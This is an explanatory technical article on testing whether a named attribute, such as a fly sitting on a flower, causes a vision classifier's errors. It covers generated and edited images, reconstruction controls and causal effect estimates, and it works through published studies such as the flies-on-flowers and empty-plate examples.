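# Testing whether a named attribute causes a vision model's errors by generating images

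## What a generated image test measures

A vision model takes in an image and returns an answer about it. An image classifier, the simplest kind, picks one label, such as "fly" or "bee", from a fixed list. A vision-language model answers questions about an image in ordinary text. Either kind can have a good average score and still fail repeatedly on one recognisable sort of image, such as flies on flowers. To decide what to fix, anyone who notices such a pattern needs to know whether the feature those images share is causing the errors.

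One way to test whether a feature causes a vision model's errors is to generate images that differ in that feature, run the model on all of them, and compare how often it errs with and without the feature. The test is prompt-based if researchers generate the images from a written description, and edit-based if they alter existing images. Early versions date from about 2019, when researchers trained a small generator for each dataset. General text-to-image systems made the work much easier from 2022 on, and by 2026 researchers were using editors that alter a photograph by following written instructions.

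### Error slices and suspected causes

An error slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property and on which a model fails more often than on the rest. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) also requires the slice's average error to exceed the average over all the data by a set amount, and the group to be coherent enough for a person to interpret. The named attribute is a description in words of the property that someone suspects of causing the errors, such as "on a flower".

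The words for a suspected attribute can come from several sources. *HiBug2* (2025) describes two methods. In one, software clusters the failed images by visual similarity, and a person or a captioning model then describes each cluster. In the other, a multimodal model first tags images with attributes, and the software then groups them by tag. A caption-based hypothesis is a suspicion that a captioning or vision-language model has worded after being given failed images.

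The caption is only a hypothesis about the cause of the errors, because the captioning model describes the pictures and has no access to the computation that produced the wrong answers. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that existing tools give explanations that have no connection to the model under test, may be inaccurate, and can carry over the captioner's biases. They instead use a classifier that predicts human-readable concepts and then derives its label from them. This helps only if the model was built that way, so for any other model somebody has to test the caption.

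Suppose a classifier misclassifies flies on flowers more often than flies elsewhere. Many of the flies that visit flowers are hoverflies, which have yellow and black stripes like a bee or wasp. Even a classifier that ignored flowers completely would mistake more of these flies for bees. The higher error rate would be real, and "flies on flowers" would accurately describe the photographs, but removing the flowers would not reduce the errors. Flower photographs may also differ in distance, light and background blur. Because these features occur together, counting errors on existing photographs cannot separate their effects.

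### How a diffusion model makes and edits an image

Most generators now used for such tests are diffusion models, which form an image by removing noise in many small steps. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image system. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) briefly explains how it works.

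A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. The program then creates a latent, a compressed representation of an image, filled with random noise. A network uses the encoded prompt to estimate which part of the latent is noise, and the program removes some of that noise. These two steps repeat until no noise is left, and a decoder turns the clean latent into pixels. The network takes in the prompt through cross-attention, which computes how strongly each word should affect each region of the image. At every step, the network also estimates the noise using an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two estimates so that the image matches the prompt more closely.

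With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, the same starting noise and prompt always give the same image. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) points out that different starting noise gives a drastically different image even when the prompt is unchanged. Two batches of images from two prompts can therefore be compared only as groups.

A photograph has no recorded starting noise, so an editing program has to find noise that approximately reproduces it, a process called inversion. The program runs the deterministic sampling steps backwards from the photograph to a noisy latent. Running the steps forwards from that latent, with a description of the photograph as the prompt, returns something close to the original. Changing one word of the description and running forwards again produces the edit. To preserve the composition, *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with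 Cross Attention Control* injects the attention maps from the first forward run into the second.

The backward run is only approximate. *FreeInv* (2025) reports that plain DDIM inversion drifts from its path and distorts the reconstruction, and that the quality of the reconstruction limits every later edit. *Noise Map Guidance* (2024) explains that null-text inversion reduces the drift by adjusting the numbers that represent the empty prompt at each step until the forward path lies close to the backward one. Newer editors such as FLUX.2 and Gemini Image take a photograph and an instruction ("put a yellow flower under the fly"), so the user can skip these steps, but they can still make changes that the user didn't ask for.

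### Three differences in error rate

Take images with one correct label, say "fly", and let $e(x)$ be 1 if the model's answer to image $x$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $A = 1$ mean that the named attribute is present. The observed gap on real images is

$$\Delta_{\text{obs}} = \Pr(e = 1 \mid A = 1) - \Pr(e = 1 \mid A = 0).$$

For a prompt-based test, let $G(p)$ be a random picture that the generator makes from prompt $p$, and let $p + a$ be the same prompt with the attribute added. Then

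$$\Delta_{\text{prompt}} = \Pr\big(e(G(p + a)) = 1\big) - \Pr\big(e(G(p)) = 1\big).$$

*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) centres on this comparison, searching for captions that give a higher failure rate than the bare label does.

For an edit-based test, let $E(x_i, a)$ be photograph $x_i$ after an edit that adds the attribute, and $E(x_i, \varnothing)$ the same photograph after a pass through the same editor with no attribute changed. That second image is the reconstruction control. Over $n$ photographs,

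$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[e(E(x_i, a)) - e(E(x_i, \varnothing))\big] = \frac{n_{+} - n_{-}}{n},$$

where $n_{+}$ counts the photographs that the model gets wrong only with the attribute and $n_{-}$ those it gets wrong only without it.

Even though somebody chose the prompts, the prompt-based gap can still mix the effect of the flower with the effects of whatever tends to appear with it, because the generator learned from captioned pictures. If the flies on flowers in those pictures were often hoverflies, a request for a fly on a flower may well produce a hoverfly. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) makes the same point about an earlier type of generator, which learned to draw images given an attribute and reproduces the associations in its data. A smaller problem is that some baseline pictures, generated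 from a prompt for "a fly", will contain flowers, which narrows the gap if flowers do cause errors. An edit starts from a picture of a particular fly and, if it works as intended, leaves that fly unchanged.

### The causal concept effect

All this is an attempt to estimate the attribute effect, the average change in a model's error rate when somebody adds or removes the named attribute and holds everything else fixed. The quantity goes back to Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. For a classifier $f$, an image $I$ and a concept $C_0$ that is either present or absent, they define

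$$\text{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)].$$

The subscript $g$ stands for the process that turns concepts into an image. The operator $do$, from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means that someone sets the concept by intervention, regardless of what would normally determine it. Statisticians call the same quantity an average treatment effect. Replacing the classifier's output $f(I)$ with the error indicator $e(I)$ gives the attribute effect.

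Goyal's group showed how a causal effect differs from a plain correlation, using drawings of single bars. The bars were horizontal or vertical, red or green, and a small network classified their orientation. In one version, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. Because the group could recolour any bar without changing anything else, they knew that the true effect of colour on the network's output was 0.00. Yet the average score for "horizontal" differed by 0.21 between red and green bars. Even a perfect network would show a gap of about 0.2 if the two orientations were equally common, since 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones would be horizontal. Comparing only images with the same correct label, as the three formulas above do, removes this confusion but leaves others, such as the species of fly.

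They also tried to recover the true effect with a learned generator, a variational autoencoder, and had mixed success. When red was on 99% of horizontal and 1% of vertical bars, the true effect was 0.58. Generating pairs of images from scratch, with the same random latent and only the colour setting changed, gave an estimate of 0.59. Encoding existing images and regenerating them in the other colour gave 0.30. When red was on 99% of horizontal and 50% of vertical bars, the true effect was 0.39, and the estimates were 0.44 from the pairs made from scratch and 0.04 from the altered images. These were small generators from 2019, so the results don't predict how current editors would perform, but they show that an estimate based on edited images can miss most of a real effect.

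### What the reconstruction control removes

That experiment compared the altered image with the untouched original. Besides the attribute, those two images differ in side changes, which are other features of the scene that changed along with the attribute, such as a brighter background behind the new flower. They also differ in generator artifacts, which are traces of the generator itself, such as odd texture. Dash and colleagues reason that reconstructions are never perfect copies, so they compare the altered image with a reconstruction from the same latent.

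The correction can be large. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) ran 500 images through the instruction editor Qwen-Image-Edit twice, once to remove an object and once, as a control, with an instruction to preserve the content. The vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer on 9.4% of the images after a removal and on 3.6% after the control pass. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the rates were 13.8% and 8.0%. Without the control, a reader would have attributed all the changes after a removal to the missing object. In a test on medical images, however, *PRISM* (2025) found that a classifier's outputs hardly changed between the original images and their reconstructions. The control is worth running for each pairing of editor and model, because the result for one pairing doesn't predict the result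 for another.

Subtraction cancels an artifact only when the artifact raises or lowers the error rate by the same amount in the edited image and the reconstruction. A texture that the editor lays over the whole frame is likely to cancel if both images use the same settings and latent. A visible seam around the inserted flower does not cancel, because the reconstruction has no flower and so no seam. Side changes don't cancel either, because they occur only in the edited image. Subtraction also doesn't work cleanly if a faint texture causes errors only when a flower is present.

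Another check helps with seams. Goyal's group proposed estimating the effect of something that should have none. They added a random dummy concept to images of digits and measured an effect of 0.003. For the fly, one could replace the flower with a plain green leaf of the same size. If the leaf produces as many errors as the flower, the name "flower" is wrong or at least too narrow. If the leaf produces no errors, that is reassuring but not proof, and Goyal's group doesn't treat its own check as proof either.

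### Four conditions for a valid test

The paired difference equals the attribute effect only if the attribute actually changes, nothing else that affects the model's output changes, the correct answer stays the same, and the images resemble those the model will process in use.

Image editors sometimes fail to make the requested change. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, blinded annotators made 180 judgments on 60 image pairs and found that the object meant to be removed was gone in 93.3% of them. Failed edits usually pull the measured effect towards zero, so an attribute that causes errors can appear not to.

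If an edit changes other features along with the named attribute, it is confounded, and its effect on the model can't be attributed to that attribute. In *Causal-Adapter* (2025), the word "old" added glasses to a man's face in one run but not in another, depending on how the inversion prompt had described the original image. To catch unintended changes, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) locates the region that the edit should change and requires sufficient change inside it and minimal change outside. This check would catch a new background, but not glasses on a face that was supposed to age, because the glasses are inside the permitted region.

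Researchers also disagree about what "everything else" includes. Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, want an intervention to include its natural consequences, so a person made older should probably also go grey. Goyal et al. define an intervention as changing one concept while holding the others fixed, though they acknowledge that this may be impossible, for instance when two concepts exclude each other. Their definition is better for testing a named attribute, because if grey hair causes the errors, a test that changes both age and hair colour could wrongly attribute them to age.

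Label preservation fails when the new flower hides most of the fly, or when the editor redraws the fly as a bee because its training images contain so many bees on flowers. "Bee" is then the right answer, but the scorer marks it wrong. This error is worse than a failed edit because it creates a false effect. In the same human audit, annotators judged the question still coherent and answerable in 86.1% of cases. The remaining 13.9% could account for a measured effect of a few points.

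The last condition is that the result applies only to images like those tested. Generators tend to produce typical poses and clean compositions, and filtering narrows the range further. Of 8,000 candidate images from one dataset, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* retained 35.5% after discarding edits that looked unreliable, so any effect it measured applies to pictures that the editor handles well. The best remedy is to check the result on real photographs. Augustin and colleagues generated images suggesting that a classifier built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, mistakes a spoon on a wooden table for a "wooden spoon". They then retrieved real pictures of that scene, and the classifier made the same mistake.

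### Reliance on an attribute and errors caused by it

A model relies on an attribute if changing the attribute changes the model's output. This reliance does not necessarily cause errors. A flower might lower a classifier's score for "fly" from 0.95 to 0.80 and leave the answer right every time. Reliance can also reduce some errors while increasing others. A classifier that treats flowers as evidence of bees will make more mistakes on flies that sit on flowers and fewer on bees that do. Averaging over both labels could give an effect near zero even for a model that relies heavily on flowers. People worry most about a case Augustin and colleagues mention, in which the attribute alone is enough to produce the label, as when graffiti leads a classifier to report a freight car that is not there.

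The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Dash and colleagues studied a classifier trained to predict which celebrity photographs people had labelled "attractive". Raising the brightness changed its answer on 19.2% of faces, and editing the face to have brown hair and pale skin changed it on 18.6%. The brightness changes were split almost equally between the two directions, for a net shift of −0.001, while nearly all the changes from the hair and skin edit were towards "attractive", for a net shift of 0.164. It is better to publish both $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$, because the net shift alone would make the classifier look unaffected by brightness, and the number of changed answers alone would make the two edits look about equal.

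Another family of methods, whose results are also called "counterfactuals", searches for a small, realistic change to an image that makes the model give a chosen answer. The search may change several features to get that answer. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) shows one edit that changes hair colour, gender and makeup at once. In a generated image test, the tester instead chooses the attribute in advance and records whatever answer the model gives.

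### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a classifier misclassifies 30% of real photographs of flies on flowers and 10% of real photographs of flies elsewhere, an observed gap of 20 percentage points. A researcher runs a captioning model on the failures and gets "on a flower" as a possible cause. To test this, the researcher takes 200 photographs of flies without flowers and uses the same image editor to make two versions of each, a plain reconstruction and one with a flower added.

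| | Right with flower | Wrong with flower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in reconstruction | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Wrong in reconstruction | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The model makes 20 errors on the reconstructions and 24 on the flower versions. It gets nine photographs wrong only in the flower version and five only in the reconstruction, so the paired effect is (9 − 5)/200, or 2 percentage points.

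The exact McNemar test checks whether the 2-point difference could be due to chance. It uses only the 14 photographs whose result changed, because the 186 on which both versions are right or both wrong don't help to decide. If the flower made no difference, each of the 14 would be equally likely to change in either direction. The chance of nine or more changing in one given direction would then be the same as the chance of nine or more heads in 14 coin tosses, which is 3,473/16,384, or about 0.21. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a two-sided exact p-value of about 0.42.

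Adding a flower produced four extra errors in these 200 photographs, whereas it should have produced about 40 if it accounted for the whole 20-point gap. The p-value of 0.42 does not show that the flower is harmless, since a small test can miss a real effect. But an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to +6 points, so even its upper end is less than a third of the gap. Provided the four conditions hold, the flower explains little of the gap, and the researcher would do better to look at the species of fly or the distance of the camera.

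The test added flowers only to pictures that had none, so it doesn't rule out that a flower causes more errors in the kind of picture where flowers usually occur, for example when the fly is small and striped. Removing the flowers from the real flower photographs, with a reconstruction of each photograph as the control, would show whether it does.

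## Flies on flowers: adding the suspected cause to the prompt

The flies on flowers come from a 2022 study in which Wiles and colleagues looked for errors in a ResNet-50, a classifier design from the mid-2010s that researchers still use as a reference. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The group generated all the pictures with Imagen, a text-to-image model, instead of starting from photographs that the classifier had got wrong. They took their suspected causes from Flamingo, a model that describes images in words.

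### How the search works

The search starts with a bare prompt for one class, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". Imagen generates a large batch of images from the prompt, and the classifier labels each one. The group counts an image as a failure only if the classifier's top three labels include neither the correct label nor a close relative of it in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree. Near misses, such as mistaking one breed of cat for another, therefore don't count as failures.

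A program then sorts the failures by the wrong answer given and, for each answer, clusters the images by visual similarity, as measured by a pretrained network. This clustering is optional and mainly saves computation.

Next, Flamingo captions the misclassified images. The researchers gave it three photographs with hand-written descriptions in short sentences as examples, and made it continue the original prompt so the caption always includes the class name. For one misclassified fly, it added four sentences: the background was blurred, the fly was in focus, the fly was on a yellow flower, and the background was green. For a whole cluster, the program picks the combination of sentences that best fits all the images.

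Each caption is a hypothesis about the errors, which the group tested by using the caption as a new prompt. If the model makes errors more often on the new images than on those from the original prompt, the caption describes something associated with the errors. Finally, to shorten the caption, the program tries each sentence separately with the original prompt, keeps the most promising one, and drops its adjectives. This changed "on a yellow flower" to "on a flower".

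This last step is the most important one for finding a cause, because a four-sentence caption contains several possible causes. But separating them in the prompt doesn't guarantee that they are separate in the images. Imagen may well blur the background whenever it draws a flower, even if the prompt doesn't mention blur. The published results also give the failure rate only for the winning sentence, "it is on a flower", so readers can't compare it with the rate for "the background is blurred".

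### A ratio of 497 and a rate of 0.72%

The group picked three classes at random and chose by hand one wrong answer to track for each. For every prompt, they generated images until the classifier had given that wrong answer 20 times.

| Class | Sentence added | All failures, bare prompt → sentence added | Wrong answer followed | Its rate, bare prompt → sentence added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
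| Persian cat | the background is green | 0.11% → 0.64% | snow leopard | 0.00022% → 0.0032% | 14 |
| Fly | it is on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | bee | 0.0014% → 0.72% | 497 |
| Crayfish | it is in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | chainlink fence | 0.00047% → 1.73% | 3,721 |

With the bare fly prompt, the classifier mistook 20 flies for bees in about 1.4 million images, or one in 70,000. With the flower prompt, it made 20 such mistakes in about 2,800 images, or one in 140. The second rate is about 500 times the first because the first is almost zero. If the classifier had answered "bee" for 1% of the bare-prompt images, the same rise of 0.72 percentage points would have given a ratio of 1.7.

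The difference in error rate is more useful for deciding what to repair. Adding the flower raised the total failure rate by 3.6 percentage points, and bee answers make up only a fifth of that rise. The other four fifths are flies on flowers that the classifier took for something else, which the simple explanation that flowers suggest bees does not cover. The share is even smaller for the cats, where snow leopard answers make up less than 1% of the added failures and the most common mistake on the bare prompt was lynx.

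The group ran the same search on 36 more pairs of classes, where ratios and percentage-point rises can rank the effects differently. Describing a feather boa as white and fluffy raised the rate of "Maltese dog" answers from 4.59% to 41.67%. The rate grew only ninefold, but its rise of 37 percentage points was more than twenty times the rise for crayfish in nets.

Chance does not explain the difference in error rates between the two fly prompts with Imagen and this ResNet-50. A rate based on 20 errors is uncertain by roughly a fifth to a quarter, so an approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from 270 to 920. The group also repeated the comparison ten times, and the classifier's top answer was "bee" for an average of 0.58% of the flower images and none of the plain ones (p = 0.00015). The p-value cannot be used to determine which difference between the two batches of images is responsible.

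### Mistaken flies or real bees

If Imagen sometimes drew a bee when asked for a fly, that failure of label preservation could by itself explain why the flower prompt led to more bee answers. The group examined ten images from each of 200 classes and found the wrong object in 3.95% of them, and an object from the wrong WordNet family in 1.45%. Both figures are larger than the 0.72% that needs explaining. But they are averages over many classes, including porcupines, which Imagen systematically got wrong, so they don't show how often it drew a bee instead of a fly on a flower. The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 supposed bees really were bees, though a person could have checked them in a minute.

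The paper's fly tests on two vision transformers, a newer type of classifier, give better evidence of whether the images really showed bees. On images of flies with flowers, ViT-B/32 answered "bee" 0.023% of the time and ViT-B/8 only 0.0027%. Both gave that answer for 0.0002% of plain fly images. If seven in every thousand flower images had really shown bees, these two stronger classifiers should have labeled most of them as bees. They answered "bee" about 30 and 270 times less often than the ResNet-50 did, so nearly all of the ResNet-50's "bee" answers must have been mistakes. Flowers made the mistake more common in all three models, but by 2022 a better classifier already made it on only about one flower image in 37,000.

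### Other generators and photographs from the web

To check that the result was not specific to Imagen, the group generated 30 images per prompt with each of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, for flies and crayfish only. They also took 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search. The p-values below come from Fisher's exact test, which suits comparisons between two separate batches. If the flower made no difference, the two photographs classified as bees would be equally likely to be any two of the 60 from Google, and the chance that both came from the flower query would be (30/60) × (29/59), or about 0.25.

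| Source of images | Class and addition | What was counted | Without | With | One-sided exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | fly, on a flower | "bee" | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.001 |
| DALL-E 2 | crayfish, in a net | "chainlink fence" | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.06 |
| Stable Diffusion | fly, on a flower | any failure | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.50 |
| Stable Diffusion | crayfish, in a net | any failure | 4 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 0.001 |
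| Google | fly, on a flower | "bee" | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.25 |
| Google | crayfish, in a net | "chainlink fence" | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.06 |

Wiles and colleagues conclude that the failures carry over to other generators and to real photographs. This is fair for crayfish in nets, where the results from all three sources point the same way and those from Stable Diffusion do so clearly. For flies, only the DALL-E 2 results give real support, and a split of one failure against two is as even as three failures allow.

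When the DALL-E 2 prompt included a flower, bee answers rose by nine, but the number of flies that the classifier failed to recognise rose only from 12 to 16. Some of the bee answers therefore replaced other wrong answers, and the flower's effect on the error rate could be chance (p about 0.2). The size of the effect also depends heavily on the generator. Counting top answers only, the classifier labelled 0.58% of Imagen's flies on flowers as bees, compared with 30% of DALL-E 2's. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the rate for real flies.

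A larger check used the first 100 Google results for each prompt from the 36 further pairs and averaged the results over five ResNet-50s. The wrong answer became more common for six pairs. For example, "hummingbird" answers rose from 1.1% for robins to 10.3% for flying robins, and "submarine" answers rose from 0.4% for lighthouses to 2.7% for lighthouses on a small island. The reported spread measures differences between the five networks, which were all tested on the same photographs, so each result depends on about 100 pictures per query.

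For the other 30 pairs, no network gave the wrong answer on any photograph, with or without the added description. The group suggests that there were too few images for the failure to appear. That is reasonable for an error that occurs 1% of the time, since 100 photographs have a 37% chance of containing none. It doesn't explain the six of these pairs whose error rates on generated images ran from 12.5% to 75%. These include the feather boas and a white envelope with a red dot, which the classifier called a ping-pong ball in 75% of generated images. The rates are rough because they seem to come from small samples (41.67% is 5 of 12), but at anything like those rates, the errors would have appeared many times in real photographs. Either Google did not return pictures that fit the description, or the classifier makes these errors on Imagen's pictures but not on photographs of real boas and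 envelopes.

A web search can show that the error slice exists outside the generated images, but not what causes it, because hoverflies may be as common in the photographs it finds as in any other photographs of flies on flowers.

### What else "on a flower" changes

Because Imagen generates each image from scratch, adding a flower to the prompt may also change the fly's size, pose and species. A prompt that mentions only the fly tends to produce a close-up. If the image must also include a flower, the fly may be smaller, and if it is feeding, petals may cover its head, hiding the large eyes and short antennae that distinguish it from a bee. The flower would then cause errors by making the fly harder to see, not because the vision model associates flowers with bees, and these two problems need different fixes.

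The species of fly matters most. Suppose this ResNet-50 mistakes 2% of hoverflies for bees, wherever they sit, and never makes that mistake with any other fly. If 0.07% of Imagen's plain flies and 36% of its flies on flowers were hoverflies, the bee rate would rise from 0.0014% to 0.72%, exactly as measured, even if the flower had no effect. These shares are invented, but nothing in the published results rules them out. The vision transformers don't help separate the effect of the species from that of the flower, because a striped hoverfly is still a fly, and a better classifier would make fewer mistakes on it too.

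The "fly" class is broad enough to allow this. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 experts to check the wild animals in ImageNet's validation set and found that, of its 27 insect classes, only the monarch butterfly is a single species. "Fly" covers anything that people call a fly. They also point out that experts can often name a bird's species from a picture, but that insects are harder to identify. A generated insect also need not belong to any species. For this purpose, it would be enough to sort the flies into striped and plain, which a non-expert could do.

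Four batches of images, showing a striped hoverfly or a plain grey housefly on either a flower or a green leaf, could then separate the suspected causes. If the flower is the cause, the model should make more errors on both kinds of fly when they are on the flower than on the leaf. If the stripes are the cause, it should do badly on hoverflies in both places. The group's method allows for such follow-up prompts, and one that they tried on Persian cats shows their value. The automatic search had settled on "the background is green". When the group instead asked for a cat walking in the snow, the model answered "snow leopard" five times as often as with the green background (0.016% against 0.0032%), and its total failure rate rose from 0.64% to 8.15%. Green was probably a proxy for "outdoors". The search could find snow only if Imagen happened to draw some, which it seldom did unprompted.

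The group also looked for the origin of such errors in ImageNet's training photographs. A vision transformer had classified a generated image of a mushroom as a snail. The ten training images nearest to it all showed snails, with hands and grass in the background much like those in the generated image, while the nearest training images of mushrooms had neither. This suggests that the error came from the training photographs, but the group measured nearness in the second-to-last layer of a vision transformer that itself misclassifies these generated images. An image that the model classifies as a snail will lie near snails in that layer almost by definition.

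### The generator's idea of a fly

On ImageNet's own test photographs, the ResNet-50 misclassified 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish. On images that Imagen generated from the bare prompts, it misclassified 0.11%, 0.48% and 0.93%. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen's pictures are more standard and conservative than the ones people take. Labelling errors in ImageNet may also explain part of the gap. Luccioni and Rolnick found that 12.3% of its wildlife images had the wrong label, with many of the errors among insects and their relatives. If a photograph of a beetle is labelled as a fly, a classifier that gets the beetle right is marked wrong. But mislabelled photographs are unlikely to explain a 17-fold difference for flies, and even less likely to explain a difference of about 145-fold for Persian cats, which the audit didn't cover because they are a domestic breed.

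The bee rates give a rough estimate of how little Imagen's plain fly pictures varied. The vision model answered "bee" for 0.72% of the flower-prompt pictures, and its rate for the bare-prompt pictures was about 500 times lower. At most about one bare-prompt picture in 500 can therefore have been of the same kind as the flower-prompt pictures. People surely photograph flies on flowers more often than that. Having hardly any flowers in the baseline helps the comparison, but it also makes the baseline unlike any collection of real fly photographs.

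Generators can also draw things far more often than they occur in nature. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but the group checked 100 of Imagen's crayfish pictures by hand and found blue crayfish in nine, presumably because people photograph and caption the blue ones. A test on such images would quickly find any trouble the classifier has with blue crayfish, but would greatly exaggerate its importance. Generators can also leave out objects when prompts are complicated. Given a prompt for a salt shaker with a slice of lemon on its side, Imagen drew the lemon but no salt shaker. The test counts a missing object as a classifier error, and longer prompts make omissions more likely, so these omissions inflate the very difference that the test measures.

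Newer generators have made the narrowness worse. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, compared thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. For each model, they generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, trained a ResNet-50 on those images alone, and tested it on real photographs. When the prompt was only the class name, accuracy was 45.5% with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and 9.9% with images from Qwen-Image (2025). The same network reached 73.0% when trained on real photographs. Accuracy clearly fell with newer generators overall, although Lumina 2.0 (2025) did better than Flux-dev (2024). *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) reports the same order among older models, with 59.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 55.9% for 2.1 and 52.8% for XL, and also suggests a loss of variety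 as a possible cause.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured that variety directly. For every real photograph, they checked whether any generated image fell among its near neighbours in CLIP's internal representation. Coverage, the share of photographs with such a neighbour, was low for most of the newer models, whose pictures tend to show the object centred and clear against a plain or blurred background. Classifiers trained on real photographs are increasingly accurate on these pictures. Detailed captions raised coverage considerably, but the group wrote them from real photographs, which someone testing for a rare failure may not have.

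If almost any added detail moves a generator away from its standard picture, almost any added sentence may raise the error rate, which complicates comparing a bare prompt with a longer one. "It is on a flower" should then be compared with a sentence of the same length that isn't suspected of causing errors, such as "it is on a white wall", and not with the class name alone. Wiles and colleagues must have had some of the figures for this comparison, because they tried each sentence by itself.

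A successful repair cannot confirm the cause either. The group trained a vision transformer on batches containing 5% generated failures. Its accuracy on other generated failures rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.6% to 82.1%. The model had learned to handle Imagen's difficult pictures, but the group did not measure whether it also made fewer mistakes on real photographs of the same scenes.

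### A learned word for each class

One remedy is to make the generator draw objects as they appear in the dataset. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dataset Interfaces*, using Stable Diffusion and a technique called Textual Inversion. A text encoder reads a prompt as a series of tokens, each with its own list of numbers. Textual Inversion adds a new token and looks for numbers that make it stand for a given set of photographs. It adds noise to the photographs, has the diffusion model estimate that noise with the new token in the prompt, and adjusts only the token's numbers to improve the estimate. After 3,000 such steps on the training images of a class, the token can replace the class name in a prompt, as in "a photo of a [token] in the grass". The group learned and released a token for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

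Without the learned token, grass seemed to harm the recognition of plates far more than it did. When the group asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", a ResNet-50 recognised only 2% of the plates. With the learned token, accuracy was 90% on plain pictures and 75% in the grass. The two grass results differed because ImageNet's plates usually have a meal on them, while Stable Diffusion's were almost all empty, with or without grass. When the group used the learned token to generate empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%, a drop of 84 points from the plain pictures, compared with 15 points for grass.

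Without a baseline, the class-name test attributes nearly all the errors to the grass. Subtracting a baseline would not have fixed the test. If the classifier already fails on nearly every empty plate, adding grass can barely lower its accuracy, so the measured effect would have been close to zero and the test would probably have ruled out grass as a cause.

The group also checked the result without generated images, by photographing real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and running the ResNet-50 on the photographs. This is better than a web search because the photographer controls what changes and can keep the same plate. The group presents the predictions as confirmation that emptiness is the problem, but it shows only individual pictures and gives no error rate. The photographs therefore support the claim that emptiness increases errors, but they don't show by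 how much.

Stable Diffusion still leaves out objects and ignores parts of prompts, so Vendrow and colleagues use CLIP to keep only the images that match both the class name and the added description well enough. Crowdworkers viewed the images in grids of 48. They found the requested object and setting more often in the generated images than in Bing search results, and filtering widened the gap. Images from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, showed the requested setting about as often but more often lacked the object.

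The filter removes atypical pictures, which are the ones a classifier is most likely to get wrong. The group set the class threshold at the 20th percentile of real ImageNet photographs, so a fifth of real photographs would not pass. The filter also removes more pictures from one side of the comparison. Across all classes, 92.6% of plain images passed, but only 61.9% of those with "and a flower" in the prompt and 29.9% of those with a person. Some of the discarded pictures lacked the object and should be removed, but if others were merely hard to classify, the filtered test understates the effect.

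The group used 23 such additions to compare many ImageNet classifiers. Changing the lighting and changing the background could reduce accuracy by about the same amount on average, but classifiers that were better overall lost noticeably less accuracy when the background changed and hardly less when the lighting changed. An attribute's effect measured on one old model may therefore shrink or persist in newer ones, depending on the attribute.

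A learned token would make Imagen generate flies with ImageNet's mix of species and poses instead of its own. This would fix the mismatch that caused problems with the plates. But adding "on a flower" could still shift the mix towards hoverflies, because Imagen generates a new insect each time. Keeping the same fly requires editing an existing picture. The token may also bring flowers into the baseline images if many of ImageNet's flies sit on flowers.

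### Attributes that matter only together

A single added sentence can also miss a real cause. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) filled in a template for minivans with a viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. They tested 1,230 of the 18,720 combinations, chosen so that every possible trio of values appeared at least once, and generated 16 images for each with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their baseline was a neutral version of the same template, which partly avoids the problem of comparing a long prompt with a bare one.

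The prompt that most often led a vision transformer to mistake minivans for snowplows described a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. The model classified 300 of 1,000 such images as snowplows. When the researchers changed only one of these attributes at a time, it still classified the images as minivans, so a test of snow alone would have wrongly suggested that snow was harmless. They plausibly explain that snowplows are often orange and often in snowy woods, and that a rear view hides the plow that would distinguish them from minivans.

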